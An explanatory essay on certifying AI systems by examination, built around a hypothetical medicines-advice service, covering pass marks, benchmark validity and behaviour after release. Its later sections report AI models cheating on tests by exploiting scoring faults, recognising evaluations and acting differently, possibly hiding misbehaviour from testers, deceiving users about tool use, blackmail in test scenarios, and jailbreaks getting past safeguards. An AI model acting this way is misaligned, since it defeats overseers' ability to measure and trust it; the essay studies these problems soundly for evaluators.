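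The mix of questions in the examination may also differ from the mix in real use. Suppose a service fails on 5% of questions about adults and 30% of questions about children. If a tenth of the examination concerns children, the service will score 92.5% on average. But if 40% of users' questions concern children, only 85% of its answers to users will be acceptable. Asking 100,000 questions in the examination's proportions would only measure the 92.5% more precisely. The score can also be lower than the success rate in real use, for example when an examiner deliberately includes a much larger share of dangerous questions than ordinary users ask.

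### Levy and Perl's proposal

An examiner who sets a pass mark of 916 has decided to tolerate a 10% failure rate and, separately, to accept a particular risk of a false pass. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that public authorities set the tolerable failure rate openly, before anyone tests a system. In Stage One, the authority fixes a tolerable failure probability, δ, and a range of input variation, ε, within which the system must behave consistently. For a car's camera, ε might include glare and scratches on the lens. In Stage Two, a statistical tool calculates an upper bound on the system's actual failure probability, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than δ.

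The calculation starts with a tool called RoMA, which takes one input, creates many slightly altered copies and records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each copy. If these figures follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be mathematically transformed to fit one, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often an alteration would cause an error. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for any independent scores between fixed limits.

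The separation between the two stages is useful, because engineers can't deduce from a test how many wrong doses a society should accept. Stage Two is much less convincing. Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic braking system with a δ of one in a billion per hour, a limit borrowed from aviation. They note that the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the necessary sample size in advance. The formula is

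n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

where α is the accepted chance of error and t is the margin. Even if every sampled image had an estimated failure probability of zero, t could be no larger than δ. With 99% confidence, n is then about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer that processed a billion images per second would need about 73 years. (The same reasoning as in the rule of three would require about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure, which is still a great many.) Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative and could keep safe systems from being certified, but at this δ no system could realistically pass. The example contains no measured results.

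Fitting a bell curve to a modest sample can give very small probability estimates, but only by assuming the curve's shape where there are no data. A one-in-a-billion result lies about six standard deviations from the average, while the most extreme of 1,000 samples usually lies little more than three away. A test on those samples may find nothing wrong with the middle of the curve and still miss a cluster of dangerous inputs. Levy and Perl list this danger among the threats to validity in their paper.

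gRoMA applies RoMA only to inputs that the system already classifies correctly. If a braking system misses 5% of pedestrians in unaltered images, gRoMA's average excludes those errors, so the result is not an upper bound on the system's overall failure rate.

The method is especially unsuited to services that answer questions in words. When researchers changed single characters in the prompts to language models, the confidence figures often failed the test for a normal distribution. In one exhaustive comparison, RoMA's estimate of 94.44% was still close to the true figure of 94.61%, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε until the figures are normally distributed. That would undermine Stage One, in which the authority should choose ε to match the inputs people will use. The tools also need a model's confidence in each possible answer, though they don't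 need access to its internal workings. Developer B's database lookup may not produce such figures, and Developer C's pharmacist does not.

Levy and Perl argue for the proposal by claiming that leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests "at rates of 5–20 percent" after trivial changes in wording. They cite *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which Perl co-wrote. That study gave 11 models 160 harmful requests, each in 20 wordings, and used another AI model to judge whether they refused. For most models, the overall safety score was at least 5% higher with the best wording than with the worst, and the gap reached 20% for Mixtral 8x7B.

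These figures describe the range of a model's total score, not the share of answers that changed. If one wording made a model answer ten requests it had refused and refuse ten it had answered, its total would stay the same, so the share of changed answers could be higher than the range suggests. "Leading" is also an overstatement, since the models had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters and included several small ones.

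Some of the range must be chance, because the best and worst of 20 results would differ even if wording had no effect. But wording does seem to matter, because the researchers also compared wordings in pairs and found statistically significant differences in a median of 11 out of 45 pairs, where chance alone would produce about two. If wording can move a score by 5 points, an examiner's choice of phrasing could decide whether a service near the pass mark gets a certificate. Choosing the wording at random for each question would at least prevent one lucky or unlucky phrasing from affecting the whole test.

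### Biometric certification

Certifiers of fingerprint and face recognition already account for uncertainty in their pass marks. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for signing in without passwords, certifies such systems after accredited laboratories test them. Its *Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of the rules as active. Under *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rate at which a system wrongly rejects its owner must be below 5% or 7%, depending on the level of certification. Both the measured rate and the upper end of its 80% confidence interval, a range that allows for sampling error, must be below the limit.

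If the medicines examiner adopted this rule with a limit of 10% failures, and divided the remaining 20% equally between the two ends of the interval, the pass mark would be 913. A service at exactly 90% would pass a little under 10% of the time. FIDO notes that vendors will probably aim for a level much stricter than the limit to avoid failing by chance. The medicines developers would have the same incentive, since a service at 91% would fail more often than it passed.

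The rate at which a system wrongly accepts a stranger must be much lower, and FIDO obtains enough trials by comparing the people in the test with one another. The rules are inconsistent about which levels must meet the limit of one in 10,000. A table applies it only to levels tested on 245 subjects, but a later clause also applies it to a level tested on 25. The rule of three supports the table. Twenty-five subjects form 300 pairs, so a test with no errors would show only that the error rate is below about 1%, while 245 subjects form 29,890 pairs, enough to show that it is below about one in 10,000. These bounds assume that the pairs are independent, which isn't entirely true, since each subject appears in many pairs and the rules let up to four fingers from one person count as separate subjects.

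FIDO also accounts for the extra chances a stranger has of being accepted when a phone stores several fingerprints. It calculates the combined risk with the same formula as for retakes. If a sensor wrongly accepts one stranger in 50,000 for each fingerprint, the phone can store five before the combined risk reaches one in 10,000.

These error rates cover only attempts by strangers who present their own finger or face and don't try to deceive the system. To test resistance to deliberate attacks, such as deepfake videos, laboratories use 14 types of fake. The system must stay within the limit for each type, so good results on 13 types can't make up for a bad result on the other.

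## Whether a test measures the competence or safety it names

Even a precise score would not by itself show that a service is competent with medicines, or that it is safe. The questions may cover too little of the work, or the marking may be wrong, and adding more questions of the same kind would fix neither problem.

### The argument from answers to competence

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, trace the idea that a test is valid only for particular uses to the psychologist Samuel Messick, who set it out in 1989. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, developed this into a method. Anyone who uses a score should write out the argument that leads from it to a conclusion, then look for evidence for and against each assumption. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*,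 adapt the method to machine learning and summarise it as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A stands for the additional assumptions, and I is the conclusion. If the evidence undermines an assumption, the user has to narrow the conclusion to what the rest can support.

For the medicines examination, the argument might run as follows:

1. The examiner marks the answers correctly, so a score of 930 means 930 acceptable answers.
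2. The questions are a large random sample that the system did not train on, so the score estimates its success rate on all questions of that kind.
3. The system does about as well on the questions patients really ask, which are often vague or leave out an important fact.
4. The questions cover everything that the certificate calls competence with medicines.
5. That level of competence is enough for the intended use.

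Calculations about sample size and chance support generalizing only from the sampled questions to similar ones. Along with correct marking, they would be nearly enough for a certificate stating just that a system "answers written questions about adult doses correctly at least 90% of the time". A certificate stating that the system's advice is as good as a pharmacist's would need the whole argument connecting test answers to the quality of advice. *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, lists 46 criteria for judging AI benchmarks, including whether a benchmark's developers explain how people should and shouldn't interpret its scores.

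### What a human examination shows about an AI system

Developers often report that a model has passed an examination for doctors or lawyers, and readers may conclude that it has the minimum competence the profession requires. Evidence supports that inference for people, since passing a licensing examination is correlated with better patient outcomes, according to *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?*, a study of tests for rehabilitation professions.

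Medical examinations cover only part of a doctor's job. *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing* points out that they mainly test how well candidates recall and apply accumulated knowledge. Examiners can leave much else untested because human skills tend to go together and because they know how candidates trained. A graduate who can choose the right heart medicine on paper has usually also spent years with patients, under supervisors who would have noticed if the graduate could not take a medical history.

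AI systems that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and a single underlying dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. But the models ranged from very small to fairly large, which makes skills look more closely linked than they would be among systems of similar strength near a pass mark. A correlation also reflects how models rank against each other rather than how well they perform, so every model could pass the written examination and still be poor at taking a patient's history. Developer B's database was not built like any of these models, so an examiner can infer even less about it from their correlations.

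Examiners' knowledge of how graduates are trained is harder to apply to AI systems. Developer A's model may have been trained on thousands of past exam questions, and the examiner can't assume that it has had anything like a graduate's supervised practice.

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of candidates in a simulated American bar examination, the test for new lawyers. Eric Martínez objected in a 2024 paper that the comparison group contained many people who were retaking the examination after failing it. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 48th of those who passed. The correction matters for comparing GPT-4 with human candidates, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-4 could practise law, since people who pass are competent to start work partly because of their training at law school.

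Alaa and colleagues tested the inference directly for medicine. They matched each question in MedQA, a multiple-choice test based on the American medical licensing examination, with ten patient records from a large hospital. In each record, the doctor's plan included the same drug or diagnosis as the question. Seven models scored 49% to 75% on MedQA but only 24% to 48% on the records. When a model had answered a question correctly, its success rate on the matching records was only 1 to 14 percentage points higher than on the records overall. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two sets of scores as modest, but calculated across the seven models in their table, it is about zero.

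The demonstration used models that are now old, and the matching was rough, since two cases with the same diagnosis can have little else in common. The records also came without answer choices, and GPT-4 often gave no answer. Still, a hospital that had chosen among these models by their MedQA scores would have done no better than by choosing at random.

Later evidence broadly supports the same conclusion. In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84% to 90% on examination-style tests and 45% to 69% on tests that imitate clinical practice. These ranges come from different tests with different scoring, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much performance a model loses in practice. The review also cites a more informative comparison, in which diagnostic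 accuracy fell from 82% when models read a written case to 62.7% when they talked with the patient.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", which a clinician confirmed was now correct. All six models scored lower, by 9 to 38 percentage points, and two designed to reason at length before answering lost the least. The researchers took the drop as a sign that the models partly relied on familiar patterns of answers. They did not test people, who may also find such questions harder.

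Scores in these examinations no longer distinguish the leading models. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5 and three competitors scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination, with no significant differences between them. Today's models may also be much better at practical tasks than the ones in these studies, but a buyer would have to learn that from tests of practical tasks, not from the written examination.

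### What safety tests cover

Answers about medicines can at least be compared with what good doctors do, but people may disagree even about how to mark answers on safety. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, said that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which responses were harmful, despite several training sessions and rounds of marking. Other developers saw such disagreement as a real difference in values that a benchmark should preserve. If the medicines examination included a patient who hints at taking an overdose, the examiner would have to decide whose judgement the answer key should follow.

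Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 safety benchmarks. They searched conference proceedings and a preprint library for papers with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming" together with "benchmark", and kept those that introduced a relevant benchmark. They then classified the benchmarks in batches, and a second author checked each classification. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure.

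| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Use a fixed set of data | 186 |
| Cover only known risks, with prepared prompts or scenarios | 170 |
| Rely mainly or entirely on the share of passes and fails | 166 |
| Test single exchanges rather than conversations | 143 |
| Base their definitions on an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 |
| Distinguish degrees of harm | 36 |
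| Give a principled reason for those degrees | 14 |

Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. The sample was not random, and it gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as a famous one. Researchers built many of these benchmarks to compare models, and a fixed set of single exchanges may be adequate for that purpose. The counts matter more when someone wants to use such a benchmark for certification. In most of the benchmarks, advice to take a slightly large dose of vitamin C and advice to take a fatal dose of a heart medicine would each count as one failure.

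A pass rate also doesn't measure how often a danger arises. Yu and colleagues estimate this by multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of real conversations that involve the topic. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, refused 80.6% of test requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those about violence or extremism. Because users ask for sexual content much more often, the estimates are about 115 unrefused requests per 10,000 conversations for sexual content and 12 for violence or extremism. These figures come from the paper's appendix; a table in the main text swaps the two categories. The calculation assumes that ordinary requests resemble the test requests, and it doesn't show which topic causes more harm.

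### Safety scores and general capability

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in general capability as an advance in safety. To find out which benchmarks allow this, they combined each model's results on 12 knowledge and reasoning tests into a capability score, then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and they counted anything below 40% as low. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences and which many developers treated as a test of alignment. Many other safety benchmarks also had high correlations, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model.

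A strong correlation between safety scores and general capability is a serious problem for judging safety research, but less so for setting a pass mark. If more capable models make fewer dosing errors, they should score better on a test of dosing errors, and patients benefit whatever the cause of the improvement. But a high score could reassure people about risks that grow with capability, such as a model giving skilled help to a poisoner. Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

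Studies since then have found no single relationship. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main R-Judge score correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. When the researchers rescored the same answers by counting only how many harmless records each model correctly cleared, the correlation was 0.16.

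More capable models did worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to commit blackmail or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models. The correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the sample to 40 models, although the change could be due to chance. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that more capable models were generally safer. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covers 40 benchmarks, lists several with early evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

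Some of this disagreement may come from how benchmarks score incompetence. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and scores how much of each it completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues could compare, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, but this small model came last at recognizing harmless records as safe in R-Judge. It may have refused many tasks, but some of its apparent safety could also have come from inability, and that part would disappear in a stronger version. *LPS-Bench* avoids this problem by leaving failed runs out of its safety rate.

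AgentHarm does seem to measure whether models comply with harmful requests. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between its scores and those on a separate test of the same behaviour, though the true figure is very uncertain because they tested only 19 models. This supports a certificate about compliance with harmful requests, but not one that simply says "safe", because AgentHarm scores were only weakly related to blackmail and leaking.

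### Finding a dangerous ability and ruling it out

Suppose the medicines examiner wants to know whether Developer A's model can explain how to make a poison from ordinary medicines. A single set of instructions that a toxicologist confirms would work shows that it can, but 1,000 failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have refused requests that it would have answered if they were worded differently. The examiner may also have allowed too little time or withheld a search tool, and some systems may detect that they are being tested and respond differently.

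Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the same difficulty in a competition to predict how young people's lives would turn out. Every model predicted badly, and some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. To conclude that, they would have to rule out other explanations, such as too little data or missing information about the families. Likewise, evaluators who conclude from failed attempts that an AI system lacks a dangerous ability have to show that the attempts were good enough to reveal it.

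A test may not measure the safety it names, even when a model gets a perfect score. Wang and colleagues put harmful requests to 22 models using a well-known jailbreak, a form of words meant to get around a model's safeguards. Eleven of the models refused every request. When the researchers averaged the results over three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score. A certificate based on the first jailbreak alone would have described eleven models as fully resistant, although each gave way at least partly to another published method.

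The rule of three does not help much here, because the limit it gives after a run of refusals holds only for requests drawn in the same way as those tested, and an attacker chooses requests because they work. Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. That is sensible for unknown methods of attack, but in ordinary use the risk can be lower than the benchmark's failure rate. Claude 3 Haiku had a failure rate of 19.4% on sexual content, but they estimated that it would fail this way in only 1.15% of conversations, because most users never ask for such content.

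A certificate of safety is easier to disprove than to prove. The examiner can honestly certify that specified people, with specified tools and time, did not find the ability they were testing for. The certificate would be stronger if those people had found it in similar systems, since their failure would then be less likely to reflect a lack of skill.

### When the scoring is wrong

All these arguments assume that the marks are correct. The main score in R-Judge shows how a scoring rule can fail even if every label is right. It combines precision, the share of records labelled unsafe that really are, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A program that labels every record "unsafe" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records in the test, π. The combined score, known as F1, is then

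F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones. A certifier that set the pass mark at 0.65 would certify the program. Separate pass marks for safe and unsafe records would prevent this. The Chinese standard has a similar safeguard, which limits how often a model may refuse questions it should answer.

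Individual questions can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A system changes the project's code to fix a problem, and automated test cases check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had test cases that reject correct solutions. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the full set is probably lower, but those 82 problems alone put it at 16% or more.

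Such errors don't affect all developers equally. People usually write test cases from one working solution, so the tests can easily check for details that the task doesn't require, such as the name of a function or the exact wording of an error message. A conventional solution will often share those details by chance, and a model that memorised the original solution during training will reproduce them. A programmer or system that solves the problem in an unusual way is the most likely to fail, even if the software works correctly.

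The same could happen in the medicines examination. Suppose Developers A and B both answer 93% of questions correctly, but for 100 of the 1,000 questions the automated marker accepts only a dose in milligrams. Developer A's model nearly always writes milligrams, so the marker rejects 10% of its correct answers to those questions, or about 9. Developer B's database usually gives the equivalent dose in millilitres of syrup, so the marker rejects 60%, or about 56. With a pass mark of 900, Developer A passes with 921 and Developer B fails with 874. A longer examination with the same share of faulty questions would make that result more certain.

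## Whether a pass predicts behaviour after release

Even if the medicines examiner chooses good questions and marks every answer correctly, a certified service may do worse with patients than it did on the test. Patients describe their problems less fully than examiners do, and developers keep changing their products. Some systems may also behave differently during a test.

### What people do with the answers

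In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues report a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read descriptions of medical problems ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each one, they chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

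The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups, and each group produced 600 responses. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

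Part of the loss came before the models gave advice. They mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users hadn't given them the facts they needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. More was lost after the models answered. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

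Two cheaper tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

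The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Today's models may be better at asking for missing facts, although Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher test scores will help real users. Checking whether two named drugs are safe together needs less background than a diagnosis, so the medicines services might lose less accuracy when people use them than the models in the trial did.

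Developer A's model could still do much worse in use than on the examination. Suppose it answers 93% of the examination questions acceptably, and every question states the patient's age, allergies and other medicines. If 30% of real patients leave out a fact that matters, and the model gives an acceptable answer to only 40% of them, its success rate in use is about 77%, before counting patients who misunderstand an answer. Developer A could train the model to ask for the missing fact, but this would not raise its score on an examination made up of complete questions.

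Developer C's pharmacist can notice that a patient hasn't mentioned other medicines, and ask. But adding a professional doesn't always help as much as expected. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model only slightly outperformed doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. Developer C's pharmacist has a different role, which is to catch the model's errors, but the studies show that people and models together can do worse than the better of the two. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, add that human review can be nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. If the pharmacist spends five minutes on each answer during the examination and 30 seconds on a busy afternoon, the pass applies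 only to the slower service.

An examiner could address much of this by testing services with members of the public, as Bean and colleagues recommend. They paid each of their trial's 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. That excludes the cost of doctors, software and staff, but it suggests that recruiting users need not be the expensive part.

### What the certificate covers and when it should lapse

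A certificate can apply to a model, to a model with its tools and filters, or to a whole service, including the people who run it. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, defines a model as a program that turns inputs into outputs. It defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters.

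The same model can behave differently in different products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where standing instructions tell it how to deal with them, than when testers reached it directly without those instructions. A test of the website alone would not cover a hospital that connected the model to its own software without the instructions. Anthropic also saved several versions during training, including one without safeguards, so a certificate has to identify the exact version as well as the model's name.

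Behaviour can also change while the model's name stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive OpenAI models and measured how often each model misbehaved in 20 ways, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about its use of tools. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one model than it changed from that model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, caution that the company updated the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during these periods. These adjustments make it harder to compare the models, but a certifier needs to know about them.

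Some systems change without any action by the developer. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a system that stores memories of past conversations may later treat something false as established knowledge. A test that starts with an empty memory would miss this. Their perspective article does not estimate how often this happens, but the examiner could at least test services whose memories already contain months of ordinary use.

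The simplest rule would void the certificate after any change, much as MLCommons treats any alteration that affects the workflow as a new system. In the medicines example this could harm patients. If Developer B found a wrong dose in its database and correcting it meant a new examination, B would have a reason to delay. A better set of rules might look like this:

| Change after the examination | Effect on the certificate |
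|---|---|
| A developer retrains or replaces its model | Lapses until the service passes a full examination |
| A developer changes the model's instructions, filters or search tools | Lapses unless the service passes a shorter test with new questions |
| Developer B corrects a dose in its database | Stays valid if B follows an update procedure that the examiner has approved |
| Developer C gives each pharmacist many more answers to check | Lapses until the service passes at the new workload |
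| Official advice about a medicine changes | Stays valid if the service passes new questions on that medicine |
| A fixed period, such as a year, ends | Expires |

The shorter test would reliably catch only large drops in quality. With 200 questions and a pass mark of 180, a service whose true rate was 93% would pass about 96% of the time, and one that had fallen to 85% would pass only about 3% of the time. But a service that had slipped to 89%, just below the minimum, would pass more than a third of the time.

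Developer C would need a contract that requires its supplier to report model changes. Otherwise, the supplier could replace the model without C knowing that its certificate had lapsed.

The expiry date matters because the test also becomes outdated. Li and colleagues, who interviewed developers of safety benchmarks, note that benchmarks have nothing comparable to the version numbers and out-of-date warnings that software libraries have. People keep citing benchmarks long after conditions have changed. A medicines certificate should therefore give the date of the question bank as well as the version of the service.

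### Systems that behave differently under test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software switched the emission controls fully on only during the test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

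The laboratory test had measured the right gases accurately, and repeating it would have produced the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. From September 2017 the European Union required new types of car to pass a road test as well as a laboratory one.

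Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently under test, but a language model could learn to do this without anyone intending it, and its developer might not know. This would distort a certificate only if the model could recognise a test and acted differently when it did.

Recent models are good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 test runs and 333 real interactions and asked which were which. It scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test run as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

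Williams and colleagues found an even sharper contrast for GPT-5.2. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The medicines examination would probably be just as easy to recognise.

In both studies the researchers asked the models directly, which doesn't show how often models consider unprompted whether they are being tested. The evidence on that is more mixed. When GPT-5.2 took tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), its written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with a rate of 0.018% in real conversations. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports an experiment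 on a different subject, in which 11 of 15 models mentioned the possibility at rates below 5% in every condition.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model showed significant awareness of being tested but did not always put it into words. Researchers found signs of suspicion in the internal activity of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview for about 29% of records from the main set of behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's findings.

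Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect in openly available reasoning models when their reasoning mentioned a test, but also Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test. A certificate based on those refusals would overstate the model's caution in ordinary use. In May 2026 Anthropic described the effects on its Claude Opus 4.8 model as apparently modest but worth watching.

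*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in at least one case an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. An official examiner might need the option to withhold a verdict, in addition to pass and fail. But if more capable models recognise more tests, this option could leave the most capable ones without a verdict, unless examiners can make their tests more like ordinary use.

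Williams and colleagues had some success in making a test that models find hard to tell from real use. They took real conversations, removed the model's last answer and everything after it, and had the model under test write a new answer. GPT-5.2 labelled these conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones, and all three of the researchers' measures of test awareness stayed within 2.6 times their level in real use. As in the road test for cars, the examiner changes the setting and can keep the same standard.

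### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Some models also cheat during tests, and the examiner then has to decide how to score the attempts. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as trying to score better by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

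| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. The middle estimate is very uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model.

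Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but not under either of the others, although its behaviour in the test was the same. The right method depends on what the result will be used for. A buyer who wants software written within the rules has good reason to count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about dangerous ability could get too low an estimate that way, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. The regulator should choose the scoring rule before the test, when nobody knows which models it will favour.

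METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the general trend in AI. METR also believes a model's instructions can affect how often it cheats, so two examiners with the same tasks and scoring rule might still reach different verdicts.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A better score on a test of good conduct could therefore mean either that a model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better. METR says that evaluators cannot tell which is true from ordinary testing before release, because they would need deep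 access to the developer's internal systems.

### Tests beside monitoring and incident reports

Examinations are still useful. A medicines service whose true rate of acceptable answers is 80% would have almost no chance of giving 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000, so the examination would keep it away from patients. Monitoring would detect the problem only after patients had received bad advice. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore recommends several layers of protection, in which developers and others assess risks, build systems carefully, and monitor them after release, intervening when needed.

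Monitoring can also show how well a test predicts behaviour. Williams and colleagues used their replayed conversations to forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. Most were off by no more than a factor of two to five. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

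The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the rate after release was 35.2. If a certification test had set the limit at 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed before release and then exceeded the limit in use. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between their test software and the live service, and say they have since addressed those differences.

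An outside examiner would usually not have access to OpenAI's private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is probably accurate enough to identify common problems, but too rough to tell whether a model narrowly meets a limit.

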